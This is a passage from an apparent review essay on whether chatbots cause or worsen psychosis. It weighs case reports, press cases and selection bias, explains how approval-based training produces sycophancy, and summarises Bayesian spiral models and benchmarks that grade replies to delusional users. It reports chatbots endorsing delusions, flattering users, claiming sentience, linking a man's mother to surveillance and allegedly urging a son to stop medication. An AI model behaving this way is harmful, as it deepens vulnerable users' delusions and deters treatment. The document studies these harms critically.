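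The later depression suggests that she had an illness independent of the chatbot that would have appeared eventually, though the chatbot might still have hastened it. She recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to "a replacement friend", and losing that much sleep could matter a great deal in a child at risk of mania, whatever the chatbot wrote. Aquilina concludes that chatbots may precipitate or perpetuate serious mental illness in combination with other risks. This case is consistent with both, so we can't tell from it which one happened.

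The weakest case is that of a 41-year-old freelance worker in Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*. He had previously had a drug-induced psychosis, and tests supported his father's account that he was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He worked ever longer hours with AI tools, slept very little, and wrote about "quantum research" and "ritual thermodynamics". He called the police from a hotel because he felt that unseen forces were targeting him for his work. He refused admission and left the next day, so there is no follow-up. Caldwell and Ho think that AI probably made him worse through lost sleep, and they stress that his delusions concerned only AI. But he spent his days working with AI, so, as Jaspers' warning about themes suggests, theAI theme may reflect what occupied him rather than what caused the delusions.

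The table sets the six reports side by side.

| Case | Prior risk | Order of events | Other causes | Chat log read? | Withdrawal and re-exposure | Best-supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues: woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD, magical thinking | Lost sleep, first chatbot use, psychosis within days | Stimulant, antidepressant, sleep loss, grief | Yes | Relapse after renewed use, but also with medication changes and lost sleep | Chatbot shaped the delusion and probably strengthened it |
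| Shah and Morrin: man, 30s | No psychiatric history; occasional drug use | Drugs, then mania and heavy use together | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, insomnia, debt | Yes, one transcript | Improved under restriction, alongside medication and rest | Drugs likelier cause; chatbot endorsed the delusions and may have delayed treatment |
| Danish man, 20s | None known | Diary upload, delusions over about four weeks, admission at three months | Family illness, thesis, injury | Yes, months later | Kept using it in hospital; date of stopping not given | Chatbot plausibly helped to bring on the episode |
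| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas: man, 19 | Social anxiety | Psychosis, then heavy use | Existing psychosis, poor insight | Not mentioned | Improved with less use, but also with injections | Chatbot did not start it; probably contributed to missed medication |
| Aquilina: girl, 13 | Anxiety, low mood, family mood disorder | Three months of messages, then a week of acute illness | Probable virus, caffeine, insomnia, bullying | Yes, found by parents | Phone confiscated; recovered on medication | Chatbot may have hastened or worsened a bipolar illness |
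| Caldwell and Ho: man, 41 | Earlier drug-induced psychosis | Long working hours with AI, little sleep, psychosis | Cannabis, steroids, sleep loss | Not mentioned | No follow-up | AI supplied the theme; long hours may have made him worse |

In none of the six did a patient stop using a chatbot, with nothing else changing, and then recover.

### Sakata's twelve patients

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, drew wide attention in August 2025 when he posted on X about 12 people who had been hospitalized. Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* quotes him as saying they had lost touch with reality "because of AI". In the same thread, he listed lost sleep, drugs and mood episodes as other factors, and wrote that AI was "the trigger, but not the gun". Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, which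 relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds three patients he saw in an outpatient clinic.

Sakata was more guarded in an interview for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, saying that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but accelerates it and makes it more severe. The 12 were a fairly small fraction of his patients. All had undergone medical screening, and many had risk factors such as an earlier mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or an infection. They shared a recent, obsessive use of chatbots.

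His statements seem to conflict mainly because he uses "cause" to mean something that produces an effect on its own. He compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. But cigarettes are a standard example of a cause, and so is the trigger of a gun.

It is harder to say whether the chatbots brought these episodes forward. Sakata has seen the patients, and a psychiatrist who treats many people with psychosis is well placed to notice something unusual. But he selected the 12 because they used chatbots obsessively, so the fact that they all did is not evidence that chatbots played a part. It would help to know how many of his other patients used chatbots heavily, and whether those patients were less ill. He has not published individual histories that would show who was ill before the heavy use began.

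### The cases in the press

Morrin and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to learn from press reports. Their preprint, which Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes, covered 17 cases, and the version published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026 covered 20. The familiar spiritual and romantic themes recur, and the review describes the shift from practical use to fixation as a series of stages.

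In a conference abstract on the same work, Morrin and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not inducing new schizophrenia. That is fair, but the point about schizophrenia is relevant to few of the cases. Schizophrenia is a long-lasting illness, and most of the published patients had mania or a short psychosis. The Danish student recovered within weeks and nobody thought he had schizophrenia, so evidence that chatbots do not cause schizophrenia would not help establish whether one caused his episode.

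*Characterizing the spiral* describes a press case in which a man asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT replied that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother was angry that he had switched off a shared printer, it suggested that her reaction fitted someone protecting "a surveillance asset". According to press reports, he later killed her and himself. The replies are good evidence that a chatbot can add new material to a persecutory delusion and attach it to a particular person, but they are not evidence of how he became paranoid, because someone who looks for secret messages in a receipt is already unwell.

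Other stories concern apparently healthy people. *Characterizing the spiral* mentions a 47-year-old man with no earlier mental illness who spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues retell the story of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, who asked ChatGPT for advice about her marriage in March 2025. Later she asked whether it could, like a Ouija board, reach other planes of reality, and it answered that "the guardians are responding right now". She came to believe that one of the guardians was her true partner.

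Allyson's story resembles the spirit letters that worried nineteenth-century doctors, except that a chatbot answers immediately and at any length. If her history is accurate, a chatbot may have helped to create a new delusion. But "no psychiatric history" in a newspaper often means only that the person had no diagnosis. Pierre and colleagues suspect that a careful clinical history of people in the press cases might turn up an undiagnosed mood disorder, cannabis or heavy caffeine use, a recent trauma, or a long-standing interest in the paranormal. Their own patient is an example, since a reporter could truthfully have described her as a successful professional with no history of psychosis.

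Lawsuits also make the cases harder to assess. Jutla and colleagues note that seven new suits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing severe psychological harm, including psychosis. A plaintiff has good reason to emphasise what the chatbot wrote, the company has equally good reason to look for an earlier illness, and neither is likely to volunteer facts that would help the other.

### Which patients get into print

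Several things must happen before a case is published. Somebody must notice the chatbot use, which nearly didn't happen in Denmark. The patient or family must think it important, agree to publication and, ideally, hand over the messages. A doctor must then find the time to write the report, and an editor must find it interesting, which is more likely if the case seems new. Pierre and colleagues, Shah and Morrin, and Aquilina all present their cases as the first of their kind or among the first, and Caldwell and Ho say they know of no earlier report like theirs.

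Clinicians have little reason to publish a case report about a patient whose chatbot told him to see a doctor and who did, a woman who chatted for six hours a night and stayed well, or a man whose delusions were no different after he started using ChatGPT. Journalists select even more strongly for dramatic cases. CBS News ran *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, but an uneventful month with a chatbot is unlikely to make the news. This selection is consistent with the gap John Torous noticed between the news and his own clinic.

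This selection affects the most persuasive cases too. Psychosis in someone with no risk factors is more likely to reach a journal than psychosis in someone with many, because it is more surprising. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Among that many people, some young adults with no known history will have a first manic episode during a period of heavy use by chance. The Danish student could be one of them. The details of his log make coincidence less likely, but his lack of known history alone does not.

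Selection can also hide real harm, because a doctor has little reason to ask about chatbots when the patient's delusions don't involve them. The published cases therefore can't establish a rate of harm or an upper limit on it. That is one reason clinicians at Vanderbilt turned to the records of 215,712 patients, as Psychiatric News reports.

Adding up the published cases does not solve the problem, partly because some of them appear more than once. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, summarises a press report on clinicians' experiences. It includes a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who became convinced, after two nights of chatbot use, that her dead brother was communicating through digital footprints. She is almost certainly the woman from San Francisco. Sakata works at the same university as her doctors, so she could conceivably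 also be one of his 12 patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a synthesis from July 2026, numbers its sources as cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is a review article. A reader who saw only the total would overestimate the number of patients.

### What a full chat log adds

With a chat log, doctors can establish who introduced an idea. Without one, the San Francisco doctors might have heard only that ChatGPT had told their patient she could talk to her brother. The log shows that she raised the possibility herself. The chatbot first told her that a full copy of him was impossible, then helped her look for something close to one. It therefore didn't introduce the idea, as the shorter account suggests, but it did more to help her pursue it.

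A chat transcript can also improve the diagnosis. The Danish student's doctors were unsure whether he had a manic episode or an acute psychotic disorder. The full extent of his grandiosity became clear only when his psychiatrist read the messages months later, and the final diagnosis was mania. In the London case, the transcript preserved the chatbot's good advice along with the bad. A patient who remembers only encouragement from a chatbot may have forgotten that it also told him to sleep.

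Logs have gaps, however. Shah and Morrin call their transcript complete but add that the patient might have asked for a more supportive tone in a separate chat they had not seen. Published excerpts are also selected, and authors who want to illustrate reinforcement will naturally choose the most reinforcing replies. The safety plan for Palaniyappan and Krishnadas' patient included deleting his chat history, which was probably sensible treatment but also removed the evidence. A log also begins only when the user starts typing, so it may not cover the weeks when an illness was developing.

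A chat log is most useful alongside other records from the same days. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Sarma's group at UCSF, working with Stanford, plans to compare the logs it collects with the patients' psychiatric histories and treatment records. The Danish case could already support a similar comparison, because the student's smartwatch monitored his sleep and his psychiatrist has read his full correspondence with ChatGPT. If the dates of both the sleep data and the messages survive, somebody could check whether he started sleeping less before the conversations turned strange or only afterwards.

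## How could a chatbot's agreement turn an idea into a delusion?

A chat log can show that a chatbot agreed with a strange idea, but not whether the agreement affected the person. Several research groups have proposed ways it could. They explain fairly well how agreement could make someone far too confident, but much less well how an overconfident person becomes deluded.

### Why chatbots agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it so that people like its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second program to predict which they would prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that this program scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues,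 2026) gives reasons to expect this preference. People favour information that supports what they already believe, and they like reasoning that leads to a comforting conclusion. Validation feels good when they rate the answer, even if it harms them later.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. If the training pressure is weak, the model becomes more likely to agree with false beliefs when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The scores favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

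The effect also depends on how firm the model's answer was before training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 2.7. A model that endorsed a false claim half the time would then endorse it 73% of the time, but a model that endorsed it 1% of the time would still do so less than 3% of the time. Training may therefore increase agreement more for claims about hidden meanings or a special destiny, where a model is less likely to have one firm answer, than for claims about arithmetic.

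In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

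This is good evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is weak evidence about psychosis, because the update was fully available for only about three days before OpenAI began to remove it, and most of the reported episodes developed over weeks.

### From coursework to a mission

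Morrin and colleagues, in their review of press cases, give the best-known account of how ordinary use could lead to a fixed belief. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) quotes its main steps. People start with everyday tasks, and the chatbot's usefulness builds trust. They then move on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions, where Morrin and colleagues think validation creates a "slippery slope". The chatbot amplifies whatever theme matters most to the user, who spends more time on it, which leads to more amplification. Eventually the user loses touch with what other people take to be real and finds it hard to return.

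Nadia, the invented student, might have begun with help on a problem set, asked in January whether her boyfriend had ever loved her, and only then asked whether the primes meant anything. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that people who do not fear judgement are more likely to share unusual ideas, and that a chatbot can invent facts to support those ideas. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, chatbots tend to adopt the user's wording and build on the user's history. If Nadia writes about "the signal", the chatbot will write about the signal too. The slow build-up may also get past safety filters that a sudden announcement about earthquakes would have triggered.

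This account is weak because Morrin and colleagues worked backwards from people who had become deluded. Its early steps are common, and many people go from asking about spreadsheets to asking about their marriages and stay well. The same sequence would also fit the early-sign account, because a person who is falling ill would move from coursework to cosmic questions. The chatbot changes the user's mind only in the slippery-slope account, and the case histories can't establish that this happened.

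Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) note in a later paper, *Playing with the dials of belief*, that heavier use often seems to come before stronger conviction. They accept that the illness may still have come first, and that people may turn to a chatbot for reassurance because the world has started to seem unpredictable or frightening.

### Influence in both directions

Dohnány and colleagues describe the shift from idea to delusion as a feedback loop. A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a suspicious user tends to get a more suspicious reply. The user takes this reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, becomes more suspicious, and expresses that suspicion in the next message.

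They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user with a set level of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. After allowing for how paranoid each had already been, the chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's in the next (coefficient 0.37), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.45).

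These results show that each side followed the other, but that alone doesn't establish escalation, because the same link would let a calm chatbot calm a worried user. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the "users" were language models, which may not respond to a reply as a suspicious person would. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they give no details showing which came first.

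### Seven agreements

The feedback model does not explain why anyone would find a chatbot's agreement convincing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence, helps to explain this. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true to how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose Nadia gives her earthquake code a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes the chatbot would be twice as likely to agree with her if she were right, so each agreement doubles the odds. She is about 18% sure after one agreement, 47% after three, 78% after five and 93% after seven.

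If the chatbot is equally likely to agree whether or not the code is real, the ratio is one, and seven agreements should leave her at 10%. Suppose instead that the chatbot agrees with 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones. Seven independent agreements would then justify a rise from 10% to only about 14%. The rise should be even smaller here, because the seven agreements come from the same conversation, and a chatbot that has agreed once is likely to agree again.

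Chatbots also supply examples, and these can mislead in the same way. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that picks examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user has proposed. They prove that a group of users who take the examples at face value will, on average, get no closer to the truth, even though each user becomes more certain. Suppose 100 students each think there is a 10% chance that a code predicting earthquakes is real. Ten of them tell the chatbot that it is real, and the other 90 say that it isn't. If the chatbot gives each student examples that fit what they said, they all become nearly certain that they were right. The average estimate is still about 10%, but ten students now firmly believe in the code.

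### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this reasoning to a whole conversation. Their model has a user, a chatbot and one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure of an answer, she has a 60% chance of stating it.
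2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of the facts. If the reply is impartial, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. If the reply is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim, true or false, will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated.
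4. The user applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The model defines sycophancy as π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. A sycophantic reply validates what the user has just said, and the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50 to 70% for current models, based on an earlier study. This may be too high, because Batista and Griffiths report that models in that study switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7% of cases.

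Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). One reply in favour of the false answer raises the user's confidence in it from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. As she becomes surer of the false answer, she states it more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then supports it more often. Once she has received 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of the false answer, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

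They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of π. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened, but they were significantly more common at π = 0.1 and happened in half the conversations at π = 1. At that level, the replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes convinced of whichever answer she favoured early on.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero. In the model, false information is harmful even when it is random, and more harmful when it is fitted to the user's opinion.

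They then tried two remedies, separately and together.

| Chatbot | User | Spirals as π increases |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Assumes that it is impartial | Rise from almost none to half of conversations |
| Reports only true facts | Assumes that it is impartial | Fewer, but still rise, significantly from π = 0.1 |
| Can invent facts | Knows that it may be sycophantic | Far fewer, but above the impartial level from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then decline |
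| Reports only true facts | Knows that it may be sycophantic | Also far fewer, but above the impartial level from π = 0.2 |

A truthful chatbot can still mislead by selecting which facts it reports. If the user states the false answer, at least one of the two facts will support it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial reply would support it only 40% of the time. A chatbot could tell Nadia that a huge earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and that 11, 3 and 2011 are all prime numbers. It would mislead her by leaving out Haiti's earthquake of 12 January 2010, since neither 12 nor 2010 is prime.

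The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot works, but not how often this one is sycophantic. She has to infer that from its replies while also using them to answer her question. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she notices, discounts what it tells her and stays close to 50%. If it is sycophantic a third of the time, she is right to pay attention because most of its replies are informative, but in a few conversations a run of sycophantic replies will look just like good evidence. Selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones, so a sycophantic chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous to a warned user than one that makes them up.

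Warnings may help real people even less. Chandra and colleagues point out that two men in well-known press cases came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic, but both kept spiralling.

The model shows that sycophancy can mislead a careful reasoner, but it can't show how often this happens to people. Its user hears only from the chatbot, while Nadia has a sister, lecturers and a search engine, any of which could give her evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion. Chandra and colleagues also treat their ideal reasoner as the upper limit of how well people could resist, but a stubborn user who ignored the chatbot would be safer than the ideal reasoner, who takes every reply seriously.

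The starting point of 50% matters even more. Most people would give an earthquake code in the primes far less than a 1% chance of being real. Someone who gave it a 1% chance would state the idea in about one round in 100, and in the other 99 a sycophantic chatbot would agree with her that it was nonsense. The model therefore explains how a person who already leans towards an outlandish idea could become convinced of it, but not how she came to lean that way.

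### From false confidence to delusion

The user in this model would still respond to better evidence, so the spiral is not a delusion in the clinical sense. If a mathematician showed Nadia a result that was 1,000 times more likely without a code than with one, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence in the code from 99% to 9%, while a deluded person's confidence would hardly change.

Some of the press cases may have been closer to the first description. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a man who asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could. It told him he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions, which suggests he had been dangerously misled but could still change his mind.

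Agreement alone, therefore, can't produce a delusion. One candidate for the other factor is the tendency of people with psychosis to jump to conclusions, which Dohnány and colleagues discuss. If Nadia treated each agreement as multiplying the odds by ten, her confidence would rise from 10% to 92% after two agreements. But if she gives too much weight to all new evidence, the first good counter-argument should change her mind just as quickly. The bias can explain why the belief forms quickly, but on its own it can't explain why the belief then resists correction.

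Isolation is also only a partial explanation. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, isolated people have less access to ordinary explanations of what they are feeling. That would explain why nobody corrected Nadia in February, but not why she rejected her sister's correction in March.

Aberrant salience better explains why the belief persists. In this state, neutral or random things come to feel deeply and personally significant. Researchers associate salience with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and raised dopamine activity can make particular cues seem unusually important. A person may notice a number plate, a song and a stranger's cough and feel that all three are meant for her. She may not know at first what they mean, so she looks for an explanation, and the one she settles on becomes the delusion. A mathematician can refute the code, but the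 next morning the number plates feel significant again and seem to confirm it.

On this view, the chatbot's role depends on the order of events. If the feeling of significance came first, the chatbot supplied an explanation for a feeling that the illness had already produced. That would be account (d), in which the chatbot supplies a theme without causing the episode, or (c) if the explanation also made the episode worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues allow for the opposite order, in which long conversations drive aberrant salience, especially when the user is alone and short of sleep. The chatbot would then have helped to cause the illness, as in (a) or (b). They present this mechanism as provisional, and their examples do not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the sleeplessness.

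A rational person can keep a false belief after being corrected, because people have to judge their sources as well as the evidence, and someone who is already confident may decide that the source is at fault. Suppose that Nadia is 99% sure of her code and 90% sure that a certain mathematician is reliable, and he tells her that the code doesn't exist. She assumes that a reliable mathematician would deny a real code only 1% of the time and would always deny a false one, while an unreliable mathematician would deny any code 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, his denial lowers her confidence in the code only from 99% to 91%, but it raises her estimate of the chance that he is unreliable from 10% to 84%. She has reasoned correctly from her assumptions, and the correction has mainly reduced her trust in the mathematician.

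Denials from two more mathematicians would lower her confidence to about 10% if she judged each mathematician separately, but further denials would have little effect if she decided that the whole profession was hiding the truth.

Morrin and colleagues describe an older computer model with similar implications, in which simulated agents had to decide whether to trust an adviser. Advisers who were trustworthy only some of the time made the agents more likely to form false beliefs that they held with certainty and that could not be corrected. The agents were also more trusting in a state that the modellers equated with good mood. Chatbots resemble these advisers because they mix a great deal of correct information with confident fabrications, whereas a chatbot that was always wrong would soon lose its influence.

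This reply only partly explains how a false belief becomes a delusion. The simulation predates today's chatbots and had no human participants. Many conspiracy theorists also dismiss every expert who disagrees with them, yet most are not psychotic. Distrust of experts would explain a very stubborn belief, but not the feeling that a stranger's cough carries a message. The most plausible additional cause of that feeling is an existing vulnerability to psychosis, perhaps combined with lost sleep or an abnormal mood. The chatbot's agreement could then trigger or amplify the psychosis. Morrin and colleagues write in their preprint that it is unclear whether a chatbot can produce a new psychosis in someone with no such vulnerability.

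### Harm that does not depend on agreement

A chatbot could also contribute to an episode without endorsing any false belief. The simplest way is through lost sleep, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that fast replies encourage longer sessions. A chatbot that stopped working at midnight might therefore have helped Nadia more than a less agreeable one. This explanation could support any of accounts (a), (b) and (c), but it would not support blaming sycophancy.

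It matters why she was awake. If she was exhausted but went on typing, the chatbot may have kept her awake. If she was wide awake and full of energy before she opened the app, a manic episode had probably already started.

Chatbots can also take the place of other people. Dohnány and colleagues point out that talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection, which may make it especially attractive to someone with social anxiety. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists social withdrawal and disturbed sleep among the risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use might increase. The clearest effect of withdrawal would be (c), a worse or longer episode. When Nadia spends an evening with the chatbot, her sister can't notice how unwell she is and take her to a doctor. It is harder to argue that withdrawal starts the illness, because withdrawal is also an early sign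 of it.

Mood may also spread through a conversation. Psychiatrists call a manic person's excitement "infectious gaiety", and people nearby can find it hard to resist. A chatbot that matches the user's tone will return the excitement. Morrin and colleagues know of cases resembling mania in which users neglected food, sleep and other people for a project that was enormously important to them. Some of these users had no clear delusions. The chatbot need not have told them anything untrue, because it can be wildly enthusiastic about a sensible business plan.

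If the chatbot's enthusiasm raised a user's mood, it could have hastened or worsened a manic episode, which could then have led to grandiose delusions. The evidence for this is only indirect. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot's emotional tone influenced how users rated their own mood, but a small change in ordinary mood is very different from mania.

A chatbot may also discourage treatment. In one of seven complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission received about chatbots and delusions or paranoia, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. If a patient who was well stops an antipsychotic on a chatbot's advice and relapses, the chatbot has helped cause the relapse, which fits (a) or (b). If he was already psychotic, the advice may have prolonged the episode, which fits (c). Such advice can't explain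 a first episode in someone who had never been prescribed medication.

This is the easiest route to trace in an individual patient, since a doctor can compare the date of the message with the date of the first missed dose. The doctor would also need to know whether the patient already wanted to stop taking the medication, as the young man who called his chatbot Noah may have.

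## Do chatbots validate delusions in practice, and does it change users?

Researchers can measure fairly easily whether a chatbot endorses delusions by sending it delusional messages and grading the replies. Finding out whether a reply changes the person who reads it is much harder, and in most tests only the graders read the replies. A high rate of bad replies therefore shows only that chatbots have the opportunity to do harm.

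### Scripted patients

The simplest test grades a chatbot's reply to a single message. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues did this with 79 psychotic prompts, 79 control prompts and three versions of ChatGPT. The control prompts help distinguish a specific problem with delusions from generally poor replies. But the reported episodes developed over many messages, and a reply that looks harmless by itself may be one of many in a row that treat a delusion as a sensible topic.

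*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the same 16 scripted conversations. Each script has 12 user messages, which move from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The scripts form eight pairs, with one version in which the user states the belief and the plan openly and another in which the user only hints at them. A ninth model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying the delusion, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated.

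The average was 0.91, which the paper describes as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. Only one mix of scores fits both that average and the reported standard deviation of 0.88: about 44% of replies challenged the delusion (0), 22% were neutral (1) and 35% endorsed it (2). Scores varied greatly by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models did significantly worse when the user only hinted, and in 51 of the 128 conversations the model never suggested that the user seek help.

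These are early results, and newer models have since replaced all eight. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models with an invented user who declines more slowly. He is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and sends one message a day for 30 days. He starts with slightly odd experiences and suspicious questions about technology, and ends with psychotic ideas that involve the chatbot itself. Fifteen models received the same 30 messages, and four trained psychology students rated how far each reply recognised that he might be ill.

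Newer models described the problem in clinical terms sooner. GPT-4o first did so on day 22, and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did on days 6 and 26. The four models that never identified the illness still offered fewer facts and more comfort as he got worse.

Models that recognised the user was unwell did not always give useful advice. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently described him as unwell from day 21, but it never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested this on day 3 and on nearly every day afterwards, which Sterna and colleagues call premature. It is hard to judge whether they are right, because every run followed the same man, who really was falling ill. A second script about someone who was merely tired and worried would show whether the model suggests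 a break to everyone.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored best of the eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine* but was among the four models that never recognised the illness in a separate 30-day test. The two tests measure different things, since a chatbot can decline to confirm a delusion without recognising that the user is ill. The 30-day script may also have been harder, because no single message was much stranger than the one before. A good score on one test of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

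Both tests also use scripted users, whose messages don't depend on the chatbot's replies. The man in the script sends the same message on day 13 whether the chatbot's answer on day 12 was excellent or terrible. The scripts fix the course of the illness in advance, so the tests can't show whether a better chatbot would have changed it.

### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots had written to real users, drawing on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. About half of them had exchanged more than 12,000 messages each. Some answered a survey for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, or through journalists who had reported on them. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign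 of delusion. They had little information about diagnoses, so it is unclear how many of the 19 were clinically psychotic.

There were too many messages to read closely, so a language model checked them for 28 kinds of content, such as romantic interest or claims that the chatbot was sentient. By its count, about 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

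These percentages are rough. The researchers checked each category against human judgement on only 20 messages. Of the 12 chatbot messages that the model flagged as endorsing a delusion, most human raters agreed on 9. Of the 13 it flagged as ascribing "grand significance" to the user or the user's ideas, they agreed on only 4. The paper reports grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages, but if the model was wrong that often throughout, the true figure would be closer to 12%. Chatbots may also have endorsed delusions more often than users partly because their replies are longer, and a longer message is more likely to contain at least one delusional sentence.

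Moore and colleagues did not count who raised each theme first. Their short summaries of the 19 cases suggest that it varied:

- One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, after the chatbot had explained some physics wrongly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together.
- Other users brought the theme themselves. One supplied a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Another asked the chatbot to list the powers currently in their body.
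- Several cases grew out of fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with the character. It is hard to say who introduced a belief that began as a story.

In one case, a user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot brought up articles and other people's accounts that counted against it. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. Someone who is still bringing up counterevidence probably does not have a fixed belief yet, so the chatbot seems to have removed a doubt, which goes beyond supplying a delusion's content. However, the model labeled fewer than 3% of chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence.

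The study has no comparison group, so its percentages cannot show whether the flattery was related to the delusions. The researchers selected people who had become deluded and found a great deal of flattery in their logs. They would also need the same count for people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If chatbots also affirmed those users in 65% of messages, affirmation would not distinguish the two groups.

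Chatbots often validate ordinary users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on everyday requests for advice and on accounts of bad behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned about 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer 51% of the time even on Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

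### Newer models in the same conversations

The chat logs mostly show how GPT-4o behaved. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used them to test later models. It took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users, gave each model the conversation up to a user message, and had it write the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. This is more realistic than an invented script because the user messages come from people who were becoming deluded.

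The table covers three of these behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one. The researchers tested each behaviour on excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

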